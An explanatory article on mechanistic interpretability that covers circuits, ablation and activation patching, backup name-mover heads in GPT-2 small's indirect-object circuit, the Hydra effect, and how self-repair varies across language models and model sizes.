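# Redundancy and Reuse of Circuits in Neural Networks

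## What are circuits, ablation, redundancy and reuse?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of small computations, whose details are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those computations are. Much of their work is finding circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They can test whether certain parts produce a behaviour by switching those parts off and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

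Redundancy and reuse both make ablation results harder to interpret. A network has redundancy when it contains more than one set of components able to support the same behaviour. Other components often make up for one that a researcher has removed, so a harmless removal does not show that the removed component did nothing. Reuse means that the same components do the same job in different tasks, and even tasks that look different can share most of their components. A harmful removal therefore does not show that a component is specific to the task being tested, since it may serve many others. Most of the evidence on both properties comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

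### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream". It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself.

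Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. An attention head moves information from one position to another. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the last word can copy the name "Mary" from the second word. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in some of the best-known circuit work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components.

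After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits. Because that vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one contribution per component. (The model rescales the vector just before this step, so the split is exact only for a fixed scale.) Because each component adds to the stream, what it writes stays available to every later layer until another component cancels it. Removing one head therefore changes the input to every component after it.

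Researchers often score a behaviour by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong answer. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has a logit of 12, the difference is 3, and the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John".

### Circuits as subgraphs

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge wherever the output of one component can feed into another. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for a given behaviour.

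Researchers studied circuits in image networks before language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used features as nodes, meaning directions in a layer's activations that respond to something recognisable. For example, a car detector responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a coarser definition, with attention heads as nodes. They studied a task they call indirect object identification (IOI), which uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. Since then, nodes have usually been model components such as attention heads.

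The size of the search depends heavily on the choice of unit. The five models compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The result also depends on the search method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the answer varies with how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

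### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and letting the rest of the model run. There are three common replacements.

- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset, which zeroing also takes away.
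- Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a set of reference inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies, so the choice of set decides what goes missing. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice.
- Resample ablation inserts the component's actual output on some other input. The value is a realistic one, but single draws are noisy: McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used replacements from 15 other prompts for this reason.

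The three kinds of ablation do not always give the same result. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tried all three on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right answer, even when the head had been raising that logit before it was removed.

Activation patching is the more general operation of copying activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from a run on the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with its saved value. If the model's answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark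 the prompt mentions. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

The contrast between the prompts determines what the method can find. Swapping in an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the parts that track language. The method misses parts that both prompts need equally, such as whatever establishes that the answer should be a place, whereas zero ablation would disable them along with the rest. This matters for reuse because matched prompts tend to share general-purpose machinery.

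Patching can run in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and asks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and asks whether the behaviour comes back, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Resample ablation is a form of noising. It is tempting to think of the two directions as mirror images, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that they are not with a made-up circuit in which components A and B feed a component C:

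| Wiring | Noise A alone | Denoise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | behaviour breaks | nothing changes |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | nothing changes | behaviour returns |

Redundancy resembles the OR row. An experimenter who ablates A and B one at a time will see no effect either time and conclude that neither matters. Denoising finds both, but it can also mislead. Restoring one late component can bring back the whole behaviour, because its saved output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists redundant circuits among the reasons why a patching result can mislead. It recommends relying on a combination of results instead: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not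 used in the search.

### Direct and total effect

A component can help produce the right answer by adding directly to that answer's logit or by producing output that later components use. McGrath and colleagues distinguish these two ways with definitions from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the model's output when all downstream components recompute. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the run without the ablation.

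Rushing and Nanda give a small example. An attention head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. With the rest of the model frozen, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. When they let the rest of the model respond, the logit falls by only 0.2. Later components have changed their own contributions by the remainder:

compensation = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

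The calculation assumes that the replacement output contributes roughly nothing to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda find that this holds for most heads under resample ablation. The result can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.9, the same subtraction would give −0.4, which would mean that later components depended on the head and did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

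One would naively expect breakage, since removing a component that others rely on should do more damage than the loss of its own contribution alone. A total effect smaller than the direct effect therefore suggests that other components have compensated. This compensation is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect when it involves whole attention layers. Primary components carry the behaviour in the intact model, while backup components matter only after the primary ones are removed.

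However, a small total effect does not prove that a backup exists. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system whose output is x plus a response to x. In one version, the response is 0 when x has its normal value and equals that value when x is missing, so the output stays the same. In the other, the response is always −x, so deleting x also leaves the output unchanged, but only because a later part was already cancelling x.

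### Faithfulness, completeness and overlap

Wang and colleagues used numbers to measure how good a circuit is. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. F(C) is the value of F when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, meaning that the circuit alone does about as well as the full model.

Faithfulness is too weak a test where there is redundancy. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the model's full logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure a difference of 3 and report perfect faithfulness, despite missing half the mechanism. Completeness requires that a circuit leave out nothing that matters, and it is tested by removing the same components from the circuit and the model. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M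 without K)| should be small. If K is all of C₁, the circuit is empty and scores about 0, but the model still has C₂ and scores 3, which shows that C₁ is incomplete.

A circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets, so checking them all is impractical. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search to make the mismatch as large as possible.

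They added a third criterion, minimality, which requires every component in the circuit to make a difference in at least one damaged version of the circuit. In the toy model, each part of C₁ matters once C₂ is removed, even though none matters while C₂ is intact, so the union of C₁ and C₂ meets this criterion. Heimersheim and Nanda note that many published circuits are not claimed to be minimal.

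None of these criteria compares the circuits for different tasks, so researchers commonly use the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components with six in common have an index of 6/14, or 0.43. The index needs a baseline because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two circuits chosen at random would have an index of about 0.05 if each contained a tenth of the model's components, and about 0.33 if each contained half.

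Overlap does not show whether the shared parts matter to each task, so Li and Subramani also measure specificity by ablation. They take the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit and subtract the average accuracy it loses when they remove other tasks' circuits. If these losses were 40 and 38 percentage points, the difference would be 2 points, and the circuit would not be very specific to that task.

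### Three things that look like redundancy

The word "redundancy" covers situations that call for different evidence.

Compensation is a change in the network's behaviour after damage. Suppose head A adds 2 to the correct answer's logit and head B adds nothing, but B adds 1.4 once A is removed. To establish compensation, a researcher has to measure B's direct effect before and after the removal and show that it changed.

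Parallel pathways are active at the same time in the undamaged model. Here A and B each add 1 from the start, and either is enough for the model to give the right answer. If A is removed, B still adds 1, so the behaviour survives without any self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This helps explain why ablation misses them, but it hides the difference between backup heads and parallel pathways, because both inputs to a plain OR gate are on all along.

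The search process can produce multiple circuit descriptions of the same behaviour. An automated method deletes edges for as long as the behaviour holds up, and two runs may keep different edges and pass the same tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that structurally different subgraphs could perform the same function, and suggest that discovery methods draw from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. Parallel pathways are one source of these differences, since the method deletes one pathway if the other is enough to maintain the behaviour. But finding two valid subgraphs does not show that either would take over if the other failed.

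Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their interchangeable circuits to degeneracy in biology, citing a 2001 article by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally. Degeneracy means that structurally different elements can perform the same function, as when several three-letter codons of the genetic code specify the same amino acid. It is probably a better comparison for neural networks than redundancy in the strict sense, which means identical copies. Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that training would favour perfectly redundant parts, and more likely that parts look redundant when one examines only some of what the model does. Two heads that are interchangeable on one task may well behave differently on another.

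### Reuse within a model and universality across models

Reuse is a claim about circuits within a single trained model. Each component has a fixed position, so a researcher can check directly whether head 6 of layer 9, for example, appears in the circuits for two tasks. This check does not work across separately trained models, because the head in the same position in another model may be unrelated. Researchers have to compare components by what they do instead. The hypothesis that different models nonetheless learn similar features and circuits is called universality.

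Circuit research took the hypothesis from Olah and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020 as the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The claim covers both models and tasks, but their evidence was mainly about models. They had found curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and acknowledged that others had already proposed similar ideas. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) later split the hypothesis into a strong form, in which similarly trained models learn the same circuits, and a weak form, in which they share only the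 underlying principles.

Neither form of universality implies reuse, and reuse doesn't imply universality. Two models could develop exactly the same parts but use a separate set for each task. A model could also reuse a few heads for every task even if no other model had similar heads. Universality affects how much studying one network helps researchers understand the next. Olah and colleagues compared a lack of universality to a biology in which every species had its own set of organelles. If universality turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

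## What happens when the main heads of a known circuit are removed?

Researchers first described backup components in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced this circuit head by head and identified three heads that write the answer. When they removed all three, the model's output still favored the right name almost as strongly as before.

### How the circuit completes a sentence

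The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm can do this by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute this algorithm to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. Heads are labeled by layer and position within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

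They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only chosen routes through the network. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John, but along one route, a head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The other attention heads keep their original values, while the MLP blocks recompute. If the route leads to the logits, the change in the model's output measures how much the head contributes without going through later heads. After finding the heads with the largest effects, they looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and so on back to the first layer.

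At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) produce the same signal indirectly. Two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record at "went" that the previous word was "John", and the induction heads use that record to attend from the second "John" to "went". Induction heads normally help continue a repeated pattern, which here would mean predicting "went" again, but in this circuit their output mainly marks the position of the first "John".

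Next, at the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S is the subject, John) attend to the second "John". They pass on which name is repeated and where it first occurred. This changes the queries of later heads, the vectors that determine where those heads attend, so that they attend less to "John".

Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in altered versions of each. The resulting logit difference was close to

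2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and "name" is 1 for the original signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed signal. The position of the first "John" therefore matters more than the name itself. When both signals are reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

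Finally, three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. On average, they give 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but lower their logits. The researchers speculate that this is a form of hedging, which limits the training penalty when the model is confidently wrong.

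This account predicts that the model will do worse if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave "John" the higher logit 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, "John" had the higher logit only 0.4% of the time.

### Knocking out the name movers

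Each class seemed to contain several heads doing similar work, so Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three they knew about, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had made small positive contributions before the knockout were now the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads, which already had a role in the circuit. From the rest, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and named them backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. They describe this selection as arbitrary.

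Only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble the regular name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", and head 11.2 mostly attends to the first "John" and promotes it, although that is the wrong answer.

In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, along with the three name mover heads, which left a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads one after another lowered it to 0.81. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from removing head 11.2, whose contribution is puzzling. The researchers did not investigate the differences among the backups in detail, and they note that the backups matter less individually than the other heads in the circuit.

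The backup heads probably have other functions in the intact model and happen to be useful for this task when the name movers are removed. When Wang and colleagues gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the heads in the three name-mover classes affected its prediction of the next token.

The negative name movers also opposed the right answer less after the knockout, and head 10.7 began to support it. So the loss was small because the backups contributed more and the negative heads took less away.

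### Why backups made completeness hard to test

With the rest of the model ablated, the 26-head circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit with no backup heads, no negative heads, and fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, so there was no reason to include the backup heads on the basis of faithfulness alone.

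In the completeness tests, removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete because it lacked the full model's backups for the name movers. The 26-head circuit passed this test and also stayed close to the model when random subsets of its heads were removed.

The 26-head circuit failed when researchers searched for damaging combinations of heads to remove. They built each set one head at a time, at each step taking a random sample of heads and adding the one whose removal changed the circuit's performance most. With some of these sets removed, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. By this test, the 26-head circuit was about as incomplete as the simpler one.

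These results did not show what was missing. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and most of the others were similarly mixed. A backup name mover is easy to recognise because it starts copying names when the original name movers are removed, but a change that appears only after removing five heads with three different functions is much harder to interpret.

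### Removing the backups as well

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation* while developing a method for finding backups automatically. They used zero ablation and 96 prompts built on a single template, and repeated the experiment with four random samples of prompts. The intact model had an average logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30.

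Removing all eleven heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each head separately (0.67). For random sets of eleven heads, the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum. A joint loss larger than the sum is expected when two groups of heads can compensate for each other's removal.

Ablating name movers one at a time hides most of their contribution. The three heads together contribute 2.52 directly to the logit difference, but the losses from ablating them individually add up to only 0.30. Other components evidently start to compensate as soon as one name mover is gone. Gong and colleagues also found that the average loss from ablating a backup head rose from 0.046 in the intact model to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after they removed one, two and three name movers. Random heads showed no such increase.

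They also measured direct contributions to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups nearly tripled their contribution to the right answer, but that accounts for only about half of the compensation among the attention heads. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose total contribution went from negative to positive. These include the two negative name movers, which the published totals do not list separately, but Wang and colleagues had already seen their negative effect weaken.

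*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) also found a close link between the name movers and the negative name movers. It examined three pairs of head groups to see where the effect of changing one group depended on the state of the other. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers most improved predictions for interventions not used to fit the model.

A possible reason for the backup behaviour is copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that earlier heads have already promoted. With the name movers gone, there is less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda cite this as a partial explanation, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose each other in the undamaged model.

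A change in direct contribution does not by itself prove that the backups' response keeps the behaviour going. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the response matters. This drop is smaller than the 1.11 in the table, but the two numbers need not match because the rest of the model could still adjust.

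Removing all eleven heads still left about half of the logit difference, and the model chose correctly on 71% of prompts. The eight documented backups are therefore unlikely to be the only ones. Gong and colleagues point to two more candidates, 11.1 and 11.6, which resemble name movers and contribute little in the intact model.

### Why the measured losses differ

In a third measurement, mean ablation of the same three heads raised the logit difference very slightly. This result comes from *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running interpretability experiments.

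| Study | Ablation | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues | mean | 3.56 | about 3.4 | −5% |
| Gong and colleagues | zero | 2.57 | 2.29 | −11% |
| *MURANO* | mean | 3.48 | 3.52 | +1% |

The differences in the intact column probably come from the prompts. They cannot come from the choice of ablation, because nothing has been ablated there. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates and put the right name first in some sentences and second in others. Gong and colleagues used one template, in which the right name always comes first. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used almost the same wording as Gong and colleagues but mixed the two orders and drew on its own list of 16 names. It reports an intact value of 3.73. A loss of 0.28 can therefore be a larger or smaller share of the behaviour depending on which sentences the experimenter picks.

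Zero ablation also removes the information that the next word should be a name, which mean ablation preserves here. In an online discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a 2024 paper by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, one participant summed this up as "The ablation determines the task." Losing this information may have only a modest effect on the logit difference, since a general push towards names raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" alike. But zeroing also removes a head's average output, which could explain part of the larger loss that Gong and colleagues found.

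Resample ablation could give yet another figure. Variengien, who co-wrote the original IOI paper, judged it more destructive than mean ablation in this circuit. He gave this as one reason a stricter test of the circuit produced worse results than the 87% faithfulness score, which was measured with mean ablation.

These results don't suggest that the name movers were misidentified. When *MURANO* replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt, the three name movers caused the largest drops in the logit difference, and the two negative name movers caused the largest increases. Heads that stand out in this experiment can therefore still seem dispensable in another.

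### Dropout and the limits of a single case

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that dropout during training had made GPT-2 robust to the loss of individual heads. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, so the network has to work with parts missing. Wang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and they wrote that both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism remained unclear.

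Arora, another interpretability researcher, made the same guess in an informal online comment. He mentioned GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that he remembered being trained without dropout. Such models offer a direct test, because they should not have backups if backups require dropout.

The IOI experiments cannot settle this, because they cover only one model, from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and a narrow set of sentences. All 15 of the original templates introduce two people and end with one of them giving or saying something to the other, and the figures of 2.57, 0.28 and 1.9 come from one template. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but that model belongs to the same family.

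The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues found that ablating any one of these after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of the later ones together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, which means that the model preferred the wrong name. The MLP blocks may compensate for one another as the name movers and backups do, or the damage may accumulate until the model fails. The experiment does not distinguish between the two. Gong and colleagues note that backup heads have been documented only for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

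## How common and how complete is compensation?

Researchers have since found compensation in several families of language models, not just GPT-2 small, and on ordinary text as well as sentences about Mary and John. They have found it whether they remove single heads or whole layers. Compensation usually restores only part of what the removed component contributed, and the share varies so much between models, heads and prompts that no single percentage describes it.

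### Removing whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a much larger model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball).

One study compared each attention layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. It measured the direct effect by converting the layer's output at the last token straight into logits, and the total effect by resample ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

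McGrath and colleagues traced the gap by removing one layer and remeasuring the direct effects of all the others. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Compensation was measured by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and comparing the sum with the direct effect of the removed layer. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by about 0.6. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. This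 does not mean that later layers restored 92% of the loss.

The first and last layers behaved differently. Early layers contributed almost nothing directly, but removing them did a lot of damage because later layers depend on their output. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate for their removal.

The model was trained without dropout of any kind and without randomly skipping whole layers, so compensation can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes compensation, but dropout could still strengthen the backup heads in GPT-2. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without.

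### Layers that work against the answer

Some of the 70% did not come from another layer taking over. In the intact model, late MLP blocks tended to lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. The blocks lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that had been raising it. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 logits to the answer and later MLP blocks respond by subtracting 1.2. Removing the attention layer also stops the subtraction, so the answer loses only 0.8 logits, even though no other component has taken over the layer's job.

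Changes in later attention layers made up more of the response when the removed layer was early. When layer 23 was removed, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks. Compensation was most predictable for this layer, but very little of it was the Hydra effect in the narrow sense of one attention layer replacing another.

A negative contribution alone is not enough to identify erasure. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined tokens that a model had considered but not chosen, and added up everything that pushed their logits down. The total was similar for a competing token, and removing the eight most negative components raised both tokens' logits by similar amounts. Thousands of components lower the logit of any token in any context. The evidence from Chinchilla is better because the negative contributions shrank when the researchers removed the layer they opposed.

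In newer models, neighbouring layers oppose each other during ordinary processing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

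They then scaled one layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size before passing it to the next layer. The next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output could point in the same direction as the removed contribution. This reversal was strongest in early layers.

Patrawala and colleagues warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal may have a separate cause. They also measured the direction of a layer's output, not the logit of an answer, so their results do not show how much behaviour the next layer rescues. GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without this pattern. GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads, so not all compensation can be correction between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and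 colleagues suggest that the dropout in both families may explain why the pattern is missing. If so, dropout would prevent this response, whereas the older hypothesis was that it produces backups.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of language, and deleting a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed one attention head at a time on text from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for most models and fewer for the largest. At each position, they recorded the logit of the correct next token.

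They measured self-repair with the compensation formula introduced earlier, the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2 logits, and removing it lowers the answer's logit by 1.2. Self-repair is −1.2 − (−2) = 0.8 logits, so the rest of the model has compensated for 40% of the loss and the other 60% has reached the output. If the logit had risen by 0.3 instead, self-repair would be 2.3 logits, more than the head's original direct effect.

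For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head hurt performance less than its direct effect would predict, even when Rushing and Nanda averaged over all million tokens. The compensation was incomplete, and performance still dropped by a small but noticeable amount. Other models gave similar results, mostly in their later layers. Compensation also occurred for some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention head or MLP block comes after these heads, so only the model's final rescaling step can explain it.

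Self-repair is concentrated in later layers partly because of how it is defined. An early head usually works through later components and has little direct effect on the output, so there is little for this measure to count as repaired. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* adds that direct effects become a less reliable measure further from the output, and argues that this is why earlier studies found only late components compensating. Early compensation may exist without showing up in these experiments.

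Results for single heads were no cleaner than those for whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had expected them to be. They plotted four hand-picked heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. On average, the model repaired the removal of two of the heads, but the loss from removing them varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes the model repaired almost nothing, and sometimes it overshot and gave the right word a higher logit than before. The direct effect of another head (head 14 of layer 20) was often substantial but hardly predicted the effect of removing it. These results ruled out simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

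Models may not compensate at all for the loss of some kinds of head. Rushing and Nanda had the anecdotal impression that previous-token heads and induction heads were among these. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped heads by how strongly their weights connect them, and found that one group contained all five induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers. Ablating this group reduced the model's ability to copy repeated text by 94.7%. This fits the impression that induction heads have no backups, but the group could also have included backups that were ablated with them.

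Partial repair interferes less with finding circuits than complete repair would. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they would still rank near the top even if their importance were greatly underestimated. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components, which they could wrongly include or leave out depending on how well the model compensates for each one.

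### The effect of choosing the top 2% of tokens

A typical head has a strong direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly reflect text on which the head contributed almost nothing to the right answer. To compare heads and models, Rushing and Nanda instead kept the 2% of tokens (20,000 out of a million) on which each head had its highest direct effect.

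The filtered results show the effect of removing a head on the 2% of tokens where it helps most. They give little information about the other 98%, including tokens on which the head lowers the right answer's logit. Each head is also tested on a different set of tokens, so a difference between two heads' results can come from the tokens as well as from the heads.

The filter may also make repair look stronger than it usually is. Rushing and Nanda note that when one head strongly predicts the right word, other components probably predict it too. This increases the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling. But self-repair also appeared without the filter, in the average over all tokens in Pythia-1B.

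Rushing and Nanda mostly avoided giving self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect, because tokens with tiny direct effects can dominate the average. The head above had a direct effect of 2 logits on one token and was 40% repaired. If its direct effect on a second token were 0.01 logits, and removing it happened to raise the logit by 0.05, self-repair there would be 0.06 logits, or 600%. The two percentages would average 320%, although the model would have made up only 0.86 of the 2.01 logits removed. Rushing and Nanda do report a percentage for the contribution of rescaling, but they first limit the value for each token to between 0 and 100%. This keeps extreme values out of the average but also hides overshooting.

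### Repair in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair changes with model size in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. On the IOI task, they removed retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, much like the name movers in GPT-2 small. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they adjusted the ablation in each model until it removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then tested it on 2,000 new prompts.

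The last column of the table comes from a further experiment in which other heads were prevented from responding. A negative loss means that the right name's lead grew.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Loss at the output | Share repaired | Loss with responses prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
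| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and slightly overshot, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. The share of damage repaired also depends on how much is removed. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in each model, removing between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, the 410M model repaired about 80% and the 12B model about 29%.

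This is good evidence that larger Pythia models repair this particular damage less well, but weaker evidence about larger models in general. There is only one trained model of each size, all the prompts come from the IOI task, and most of the decline happens in a single step between 1.4B and 2.8B. The Chinchilla model restored about 70% of its losses, while the 6.9B Pythia model, almost the same size, restored 32%. The two experiments differ in task, type of ablation and whether they removed layers or heads, and any of these differences could matter more than the number of parameters.

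Gupta and colleagues also found repair in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and OPT, another family of open models. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits.

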